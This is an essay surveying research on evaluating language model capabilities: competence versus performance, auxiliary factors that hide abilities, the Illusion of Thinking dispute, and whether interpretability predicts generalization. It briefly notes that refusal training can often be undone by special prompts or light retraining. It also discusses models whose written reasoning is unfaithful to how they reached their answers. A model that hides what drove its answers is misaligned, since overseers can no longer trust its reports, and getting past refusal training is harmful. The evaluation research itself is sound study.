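One rule for comparing machines with people is to give the machines human limits. Attackers can make a network mistake a cat for a dog by changing the picture so slightly that people see no difference. Some researchers took this as a sign that networks and people process images very differently, but the two also receive different input, because a network gets every pixel exactly while the human eye blurs fine detail. One team put a model of the human retina in front of its networks and searched for changes that would still cause the error. The altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least when seen briefly.

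Another rule is to test people under the same limits as machines. Networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe stripes and swirls, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence of similarity than the retina experiment, because above-chance agreement can still be far from complete.

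The last rule is to fit the task to each test-taker. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Neural networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, which suggested that only people rely on discrete features. However, the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When another team selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply.

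One difference that remained between people and networks was in judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on this task, and all nine stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Human limits can't explain this gap, because people did better. People and networks also had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings and insects manage similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep. That conclusion applies to the type of network Kim and colleagues tested, not to every later AI system.

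### Excuses for failure

A student can pass an exam without being competent by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers look for the equivalent of cheating much more often than that of panic. When a language model passes a test, researchers check for memorized answers and shortcuts, but when it fails, they often conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human.

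In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) describes a related bias of judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, critics may expect near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's mistakes, as Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for something outside the competence in question that can hide it. They describe three kinds:

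- Task demands: the test requires some extra skill, such as answering in a particular format.
- Limits on computation: the model has too little opportunity to work before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal step before answering. One item described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
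- Interference: another process inside the network overrides the competent one. In small networks trained on a type of addition, researchers found a general algorithm already in place while memorized answers were still spoiling the results on new items. These networks were like the procedural model and the recall model combined.

It is not always clear what counts as auxiliary. Language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks rather than single letters, so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the failure to a limit of perception. The comparison is plausible if the test is meant to measure counting, but a model used to check spelling also needs to identify the letters.

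Puzzles about letter sequences led to a similar dispute. Models did well when the puzzles used the normal alphabet and worse when it was scrambled. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which the models could not do reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that do not contribute to its success in normal conditions. Applying this criterion usually means looking inside the network.

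Without a check like this, a defender could excuse any failure. But if an excuse is correct, the failure should disappear when a tester removes the obstacle. Teaching Nim sign language was a test of this kind.

### Reversed verdicts

Changing the test procedure has reversed some verdicts on language models. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Millière and Rathkopf note that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no guidance on the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples probably just made the task clear, since so few could hardly have taught the models English grammar.

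Researchers can also change how they obtain a model's answer. They can ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or measure the probability it assigns to each one. Millière and Rathkopf credit Hu and Frank with finding that models often do better when researchers measure the probabilities. Millière cites a 2023 study by Hu and Levy for the broader point that inadequate methods of obtaining answers can make a model look worse than it is.

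The right method depends on the claim. Answering a question about grammar takes more than sensitivity to grammar, so a model that fails may still have that sensitivity. But if a publisher wants the model to tell writers which sentence is correct, answering the question is the task, and a failure counts against the model.

In some newer studies, the test format can still hide a model's competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. A base model may be unable to answer a test about a character's false belief in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings may show the relevant competence.

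### What more reasoning changes

For models trained to reason in writing before they answer, the amount of reasoning can matter a great deal. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested this with descriptions of people standing in a line. Each problem gives shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewrites some statements in the form "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles everything again. The table gives the percentage of right answers from GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken. Guessing would score 50%.

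| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 names, original | 4 to 1,024 names, reworded | 2,048 names, original | 2,048 names, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

On problems with up to 1,024 names, nearly all the failures disappeared when the model could reason more, so they were poor evidence that it lacked the ability. With 2,048 names, the model still failed many of the reworded problems, even at high effort. Jiang and Zhai also presented these longest problems differently, so the extra length may not be the only cause.

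Neither success nor failure on this task shows much about whether a model can chain inferences, because the task has a shortcut. A person at either end of the line appears in only one statement. If Amy's only statement puts her in front of somebody, she must be at the front, and a solver doesn't need to work out anyone else's position. A model that fails may just have trouble finding one statement among 2,047.

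For Jiang and Zhai, a model has the competence only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. This is almost the reverse of Chomsky's usage, in which someone who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar. Because a person who made one mistake with 2,048 names would fail Jiang and Zhai's test, their condition makes more sense as a strict standard of reliability than as a measure of underlying knowledge.

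Sometimes a model hardly seems to attempt a problem. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored close to chance on the reworded problems with 2,048 names, and it wrote an average of 910 tokens (chunks of text) of reasoning on them, compared with 1,545 on the shorter, easier reworded problems. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) has a separate category for refusals and empty answers, which made up a larger share of failures for GPT-5.2 than for the Sonnet and Gemini models. In one case, a model had to join points into triangles under a geometric rule, but it described the task as computationally infeasible and returned no triangles. This failure is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the problem.

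### What does it mean for a model to try?

Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to try. The full version requires at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing words from the model's probabilities, under which the model reliably succeeds across the task's items when its output is best explained as directed at the task.

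Trying in this sense doesn't require intentions or consciousness. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test, in which the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would not change with the numbers, because the model would be following an instruction and would be right only by coincidence. The empty set of triangles would presumably also fail this test, because moving the points would not change it.

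The test works poorly when a model's answers change with the wording. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both wordings right in 56.8% of pairs, both wrong in 10.5% and only one right in 32.7%, for an average accuracy of 73.1%. A strict tester would say that the model was not trying whenever rewording changed its answer. Leaving out those pairs would raise its accuracy to about 84%, so inconsistency would improve its score. This is a problem for the test more than for the definition, because Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to identify attempts and also allow evidence from inside the network.

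A model might also try only when a problem is easy. If it attempts the 40 easiest of 100 problems and solves 38, it succeeds on 95% of its attempts but only 38% of the problems. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems. A tester could look for a prompt that makes the model attempt the other 60.

### How much help should a model get?

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Harding and Sharadin would let testers use a different prompt for each model, because the same prompt may hinder one model more than another. But the requirement that the model try to do the task limits which prompts are suitable. If the prompt for an addition problem contains the answer, a model can succeed by copying it without trying to add.

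Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a different model, so success afterwards does not directly show what the original could do. But if very little training is enough, the original probably had the capability already. They suggest that the amount of computing power this training needs could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

When a model uses tools, it can be unclear whether they count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat anything that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model, and they say that a very complex addition makes a new model. They admit that these boundaries are largely a matter of convention, which is another reason to state the tools and the computing budget along with any claim about a capability. For example, someone who pays for 100 tokens of reasoning gains little from an ability that appears only after 10,000.

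A model can also have a capability that the product containing it lacks. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, the product could not give one but the model still could, which matters for safety testing. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests also usually leaves the capability in place and makes the model less likely to try. Their evidence is that special prompts or a little more training can often undo the effect.

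But suppose such training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try to write hate speech. Most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have raised the same objection to similar accounts of human abilities. One fix is to require that the model could succeed by doing something "practically available" to it, which Harding and Sharadin interpret, for a language model, as something it has a reasonable probability of doing. This handles the example, but it makes capability depend partly on what a model is inclined to do, which the condition about trying was supposed to set aside.

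### Would a lookup table qualify?

Suppose a program answers multiplication questions by looking them up in a table of all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. Its answers are always right, and they change with the numbers but not with the wording of the question. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the program can therefore multiply three-digit numbers. They accept a similar case, in which a person can detect forged Ming vases because he has memorized every real one.

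Millière and Rathkopf's objection that a table of memorized sums can't handle new cases is compatible with this verdict if the two claims are about different tasks. Three-digit multiplication has no cases outside the table, but multiplication as a whole has infinitely many. The original recall model could do the three-digit task fairly reliably, but no prompt would enable it to do the six-digit one.

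A look-up table becomes a less plausible explanation for correct answers as the range of possible questions grows. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. Yetman argues that memorization and table look-up cannot explain some of what language models do, and that the models must sometimes process internal representations.

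Under Harding and Sharadin's test, Block's lookup machine would count as able to converse for an hour. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that "genuine" understanding may be one such capability. They allow a definition of success to include what happens inside a model, so someone who agrees with Block could add that requirement.

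### Competence with or without a mechanism

People who agree that a score understates a model's competence may still disagree about whether competence is a matter of results or process. Chomsky and Firestone describe competence as underlying knowledge, which for Firestone includes the internal rules and states that explain behaviour. Harding and Sharadin define it by what a model would achieve, and leave open how the model would achieve it.

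Even a claim about a capability defined by results goes beyond the observed score. For example, the claim that a model can order 1,000 people in a line covers names nobody has tried and prompts nobody has written. To support this claim, a tester has to vary the items and conditions but does not have to identify a mechanism. GPT-5.4's results at high effort are good evidence that it can answer Jiang and Zhai's questions about lines of up to 1,024 people, whether it reconstructs the line or uses the shortcut. The claim that it reconstructs the line needs different evidence, such as answers to questions about people in the middle, who appear in two statements each.

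Unlike a lookup table, the small addition networks contained a general algorithm, but memorized answers interfered with it. Someone who thinks of competence as internal knowledge could say that such a network already knew how to add. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it had the capability only if some prompt or setting let the algorithm prevail. Removing the memorized answers would not show that the network had the capability, because the result would be a different model.

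## Why people disagree about whether language models reason

Two researchers can agree about everything a language model did on a test and still disagree about whether it reasoned, because they define reasoning differently. At least four definitions are in use, and each requires different evidence.

### Four definitions

The most lenient definition counts a system as reasoning if it reaches conclusions that people normally need inference to reach. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies in effect rely on this definition when they report accuracy on "reasoning" benchmarks. By this definition, models that prove open conjectures clearly reason, whatever goes on inside them. But some benchmark items need no inference. One asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which a model can recall.

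A stricter definition of reasoning requires valid written steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a solution's reasoning as correct only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A grader can check this without access to the model, but this doesn't show whether the written steps produced the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search. A system starts from a problem and passes through a series of intermediate states, choosing each operation based on the state it has reached. It stops at the first state that meets the goal, so the number of steps depends on the problem. They find the same idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it searches for other ideas to connect them.

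Some people contrast reasoning with memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly, and comprehension, which relies on associations that still hold when the text is reworded. The same question can require different processes in different models. A model trained on three similar word problems may have to search for a solution, while one trained on 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

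Nwadike and colleagues argue that models need to write out intermediate results to search in this sense. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot keep working within a single token until it finds an answer. Writing lets it store a partial result and continue from there.

The search definition excludes some clear cases of inference. In the problem of the farm with 30 hens and cows and 74 legs, trying each number of cows until the legs come to 74 is a search. Another method is to double 30, subtract the result from 74 and halve the difference. Every step is valid, but this is not an adaptive search because it takes the same three steps whatever the numbers are. The formal definition also seems to include a program that looks for a file on a disk.

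The strictest definition of reasoning requires a system to apply explicit logical rules. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys existing definitions and finds that they typically involve thinking logically and systematically. Højer argues that language models don't do this. A model turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token, which makes it a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Training fits those probabilities to a body of text but doesn't force the model to obey logic. Højer therefore treats the model's apparent logic as a regularity learned from its data.

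Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model approximates logic. The first is how much the model's predictions change when a tester rewrites a prompt without changing its logic. Lin cites evidence that some models do badly on this measure, since changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples have shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The second is the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to a correct conclusion. If a model reads "If it rained, the match is off. It rained." and gives a probability of 98% to the conclusion that the match is off, the gap is 0.02. A model that chained ten such inferences, each with the same independent risk of error, would get all ten right about 82% of the time.

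The Markov argument proves less than Højer suggests. A computer running a proof checker is also a system whose next state depends only on its current one, yet it applies explicit rules. Whether a network reasons depends on which operations it has learned. Training can produce a procedure without guaranteeing it, as with the small network that learned the outline of long multiplication. The second measure also needs a restriction, because premises often support several conclusions, and even a perfect logician could not assign each of two different continuations a probability close to 1.

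| Definition of reasoning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching conclusions that normally need inference | Right answers to new problems that recall could not solve | Failure on new problems after success on familiar ones |
| Producing valid written steps | Every step follows from the problem and earlier steps | A gap, a guess or a circular step, even if the answer is right |
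| Adaptive search | More work on harder problems, with each step depending on earlier results | A fixed number of steps, or stopping before reaching the goal |
| Applying explicit logical rules | The same conclusion under any equivalent wording, and a mechanism that applies the rule | Conclusions that change with irrelevant details |

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about reasoning in language models began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers at Apple used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. They tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which much stronger models have since overtaken.

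In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the actor's own agent is also there. The other puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

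On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

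Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three people, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. The solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

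The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly right. The objection about answer length is weaker, because most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid an overly long answer.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake came around move 40. A model that was only shortening its output would more likely have produced a correct but unfinished list of moves.

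Later studies also suggest that output limits were not the main problem. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had a budget of 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and never ran out. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often moved disks back and forth indefinitely.

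The results for River Crossing were very different. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle has an easy method despite its size. If every actor stays with their agent, nobody can break the rule, so two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. That puzzle has a much shorter solution but very few valid routes, so it is the better test for anyone who defines reasoning as search.

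### Slips or missing reasoning?

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly on larger puzzles even if it has the right method. Suppose a solver uses the right method for the Tower of Hanoi but makes a mistake on 1% of moves, and a single mistake spoils the solution. It will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) develops a more realistic version of this idea. The researchers asked models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution and supplied a rule that determines which disk to move at each step, so the models did not have to work out a method. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that the models could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still fell as *c* increased.

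They attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the earlier text. These errors add up as the task gets longer, and the model gives a wrong output once they cross a threshold. If errors can go in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy becomes:

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here *a* is the chance of getting the whole task right, *c* is its length and *r* reflects how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If each step instead had the same independent risk of error, and accuracy at 100 steps was still 63%, it would fall much more gradually, from about 80% at 50 steps to 40% at 200.

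The general formula fitted the results well for most combinations of eight tasks and three models. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt made the model follow one method.

A good fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause, because a version of the formula that treated the errors as uncorrelated fitted about as well. An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash is more persuasive. Prompting the model to label each digit with its place in the number raised its multiplication accuracy above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt, as expected if the model had been losing track of digits.

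If slips are the problem, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a small model for one move at a time. It repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other, and it discards badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the right move is:

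pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With *p* at 99%, a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error, and a four-vote lead gives a 99% chance.

Running code also helps. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved 1% of problems about deep circuits without tools and 88% when they could write and run programs.

None of these successes would necessarily change Shojaee and colleagues' minds. They didn't allow tools because they wanted to test the reasoning process, and they compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Their conclusion depends on defining reasoning to include carrying out a long series of steps reliably and without help. The rules definition comes closest to this. Under that definition, failing to follow a supplied algorithm is strong evidence against reasoning,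 even if the model fails because small slips accumulate.

Lawsen's argument needs a definition of reasoning that requires only producing a general method. A correct program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi meets the most lenient definition if the model worked out the program, but such programs are so common that the model may have recalled one.

If reasoning is defined as search, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. The Tower of Hanoi requires no search once a solver knows the rule, so failing at it is weak evidence that a model can't search. Meyerson and colleagues' system solves it, but an outer program decides in advance how many moves to make. The finding that models wrote less as puzzles became harder is more relevant, because a system that searches should continue until it reaches the goal or has good reason to give up.

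### Right answers with unsound steps

Marking a model's written steps as well as its answers can give a very different result from marking the answers alone. Guo and colleagues collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems that had a definite answer. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 of those solutions (49.6%) were sound throughout. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they got 13 answers right, but none of those solutions were sound.

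In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with their reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that mismatches were extremely rare for every model they tested. Sampling error cannot explain the difference from Guo and colleagues' 49.6%, which has a margin of error of only about nine percentage points either way.

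Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes a model unlikely to reach the right one by bad reasoning. They contrast this with a task in which a model criticizes two responses and picks the better one. There, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices came with flawed criticisms, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Such rates are unsurprising when there are only two options. A model that judges 60% of pairs soundly and guesses the rest will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right answers will be guesses.

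But olympiad problems have many possible answers too, which rules out blind guesses but still allows educated ones. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first *n* odd numbers. A model could work out that the first four sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16 and answer *n*². The answer is right, but four examples don't prove it. Guo and colleagues counted "solution by guess" as a category of error. Olympiad problems are prone to it because justifying the answer is often much harder than spotting it, whereas on easier problems the calculation that produces the answer is often enough to justify it.

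The graders also differed. Guo and colleagues used mathematics graduate students with competition experience, and each solution went through three rounds of review. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both had reference solutions, but language models tend to miss logical errors. When Guo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash as a grader, it scored 76% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. Having it check one step at a time raised the score to 83%.

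The models also differed. Guo and colleagues studied two that developers had trained by rewarding correct final answers, which may encourage guessing. Wang and colleagues compared a wider range, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the grader may have marked some of its own work. Having the graduate students mark a sample of the MATH-500 solutions would show how much of the gap comes from the graders. Until then, the most likely explanation is that the problems were harder and the marking was stricter.

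An unsound solution is stronger evidence against reasoning under some definitions than under others. A model that tries small cases until it sees a pattern fails a definition that requires sound written steps, but it may well meet one that counts search as reasoning.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness. Written reasoning is valid if its steps are correct, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A model that recalls an answer and then writes a correct derivation for it produces valid but unfaithful reasoning. If a model relies on a mistaken step and writes it down, its reasoning is faithful but invalid. Guo and colleagues' graders could judge only validity.

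In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated when models settle on an answer. They interrupted a model after each sentence of its reasoning, inserted the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and made it answer immediately. This showed how the answer changed along the way.

For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed in an average of only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens of reasoning. Stopping early could save about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. Much of the written reasoning was therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer.

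Results varied widely around this average. The model kept the same answer throughout in 98% of cases where it had to choose a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. Ignoring brief switches back and forth raises the mathematics figure only to 24%. On most of the mathematics problems, then, the model ended up with a different answer from the one it would have given without reasoning, so the paper's title fits the tool choices much better than the mathematics.

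A stable answer also does not show that the later text served no purpose. The model may have been checking its answer and might have changed it if the check had failed. Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder benchmarks, where 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed, but they did not test the largest models.

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. In the farm problem, a tester could replace "14 extra legs" with "16 extra legs". If the model then answers eight cows instead of seven, it is relying on that step. If it still answers seven, it may be ignoring the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Testers can also check whether wrong answers match the stated method, as in the ConceptARC study of unintended rules.

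Critics of written reasoning have shown that models can leave out things that influenced their answers, and that large edits to the reasoning sometimes don't change the answer. Højer cites a finding that even meaningless steps improve performance on some tasks. Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it instead of giving up on written reasoning. They add that a model's reasoning can affect its answer without mentioning every influence. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that anyone who cites a model's written steps as evidence of search or rule-following has to test whether those steps affect the answer.

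### What is verbal and what is factual

A disagreement is verbal if it would continue even after both sides agreed on every observation. Suppose everyone accepts that a model can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi, makes a mistake around move 40 when it works alone on eight disks, and gets every move right when another program prompts it for one move at a time and chooses each move by a vote among repeated answers. Whether the model can "reason about" the puzzle then depends only on whether reasoning includes long, unaided execution, and testing it on more disks would not settle that.

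Højer's proposal to replace "reasoning" with "inference" also concerns only wording. A model that gives the right conclusion a probability of 98% does so whichever word people use. Højer's motive is practical, since "reasoning" may lead people to expect logical consistency. But "inference" also suggests drawing conclusions from premises, at least to people outside statistics, so the change might not help much.

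Other disagreements are factual. Researchers can find out whether a model fails because it lacks a method or because it makes mistakes in carrying one out. They can have competent people check its steps, and they can see whether its answer changes when they alter a step or reword the problem. Results will vary by model and task, and those for models from 2025 may not hold for current ones.

People confuse the two kinds of disagreement when they accept a claim under one definition of reasoning and draw a conclusion that requires another. Someone who hears that language models don't reason, in Højer's sense, may conclude that they can't solve new problems, but their mathematical proofs show that they can. People may also assume that a model that solves olympiad problems writes sound arguments, but for the models that Guo and colleagues tested, only about half of the right answers had sound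 arguments.

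## Whether knowing the process helps predict performance on new kinds of cases

Researchers can test whether knowing how a system works helps predict its performance under distribution shift, when the cases it meets differ from those it was tested on. One hypothesis is that this knowledge is unnecessary because behaviour on enough varied cases predicts behaviour on new kinds of cases. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings support this hypothesis, since they predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks fairly well. The rival hypothesis is that systems with equal test scores can behave very differently elsewhere, and that people can tell beforehand which ones will fail only by knowing how they work.

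Equal scores clearly can hide large differences. It is much less certain that studying the process reveals those differences better than further testing would.

### Equal scores and unequal generalization

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on a diagnostic set called HANS. In one of its simplest item types, the copies had to judge, for example, whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these items ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies.

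A training procedure and its test may not determine which of many equally accurate models a developer gets, even though those models behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, on tasks that included classifying photographs, satellite images and wildlife. The correlation was weaker for some artificial changes to images and for a set of tissue samples.

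Both findings can hold at once. Suppose models lose an average of 15 points on shifted data, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' familiar scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their familiar and shifted scores correlate at 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96. If the standard deviation of the familiar scores is only 0.3 points, roughly that of the 100 BERTs, the correlation is about 0.10. Familiar scores can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but they are little help in choosing between models that score almost the same.

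HANS is a behavioural test, so the BERT study doesn't show that anyone needs to look inside a model. However, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the copies also differed internally. Those that did well on part of HANS and those that failed formed two separate groups. Within a group, one can move gradually between two networks' weights without passing through much worse networks. This would let a researcher sort the copies without HANS, but the researcher would still have to test a copy from each group to learn which group fails.

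### A network that adds by going round a circle

The best case for studying processes comes from small networks that researchers understand almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds numbers modulo a prime. With the prime 113, the numbers return to 0 after 112, like hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 30 = 17.

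The network represents each number as a position on several circles. On each circle, adding 1 moves the position by an angle ω = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network first stores cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb) for the two numbers a and b. It then combines them:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

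A similar identity gives sin(ω(a + b)). Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from all its circles, and the waves reinforce one another at the right answer, as *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) explains for a similar network.

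Knowing this mechanism lets us make predictions that we could not make from a perfect accuracy score alone. If damage left only the circle with k = 14, the network's most likely mistakes should be off by eight, because eight steps on this circle cover 112/113 of a full turn. When the correct answer is 17, for example, 9 and 25 would score 0.998, while 16 and 18, though numerically closer, would score only 0.71.

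Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers predict what a network will do later in training. When a network is trained on addition, its memorized answers can hide a general method it has already formed. Nanda and colleagues found that training then removes those answers, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that performance on new examples improves sharply at this stage. A researcher who has found the general method can therefore expect the improvement while test scores are still poor.

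Knowing the mechanism helps less in predicting how a finished network will perform. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. A tester who tries 1,000 random pairs from outside the training set and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate on such pairs is below about 0.3%. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that networks learn for this task, "Clock" and "Pizza". If two networks both get every pair right, knowing which algorithm each one uses does not change the prediction.

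### 270 networks that judge parentheses

A closer test of the rival hypothesis needs models that score the same on familiar cases but differently on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training strings. One was to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other was to accept only those that were also properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

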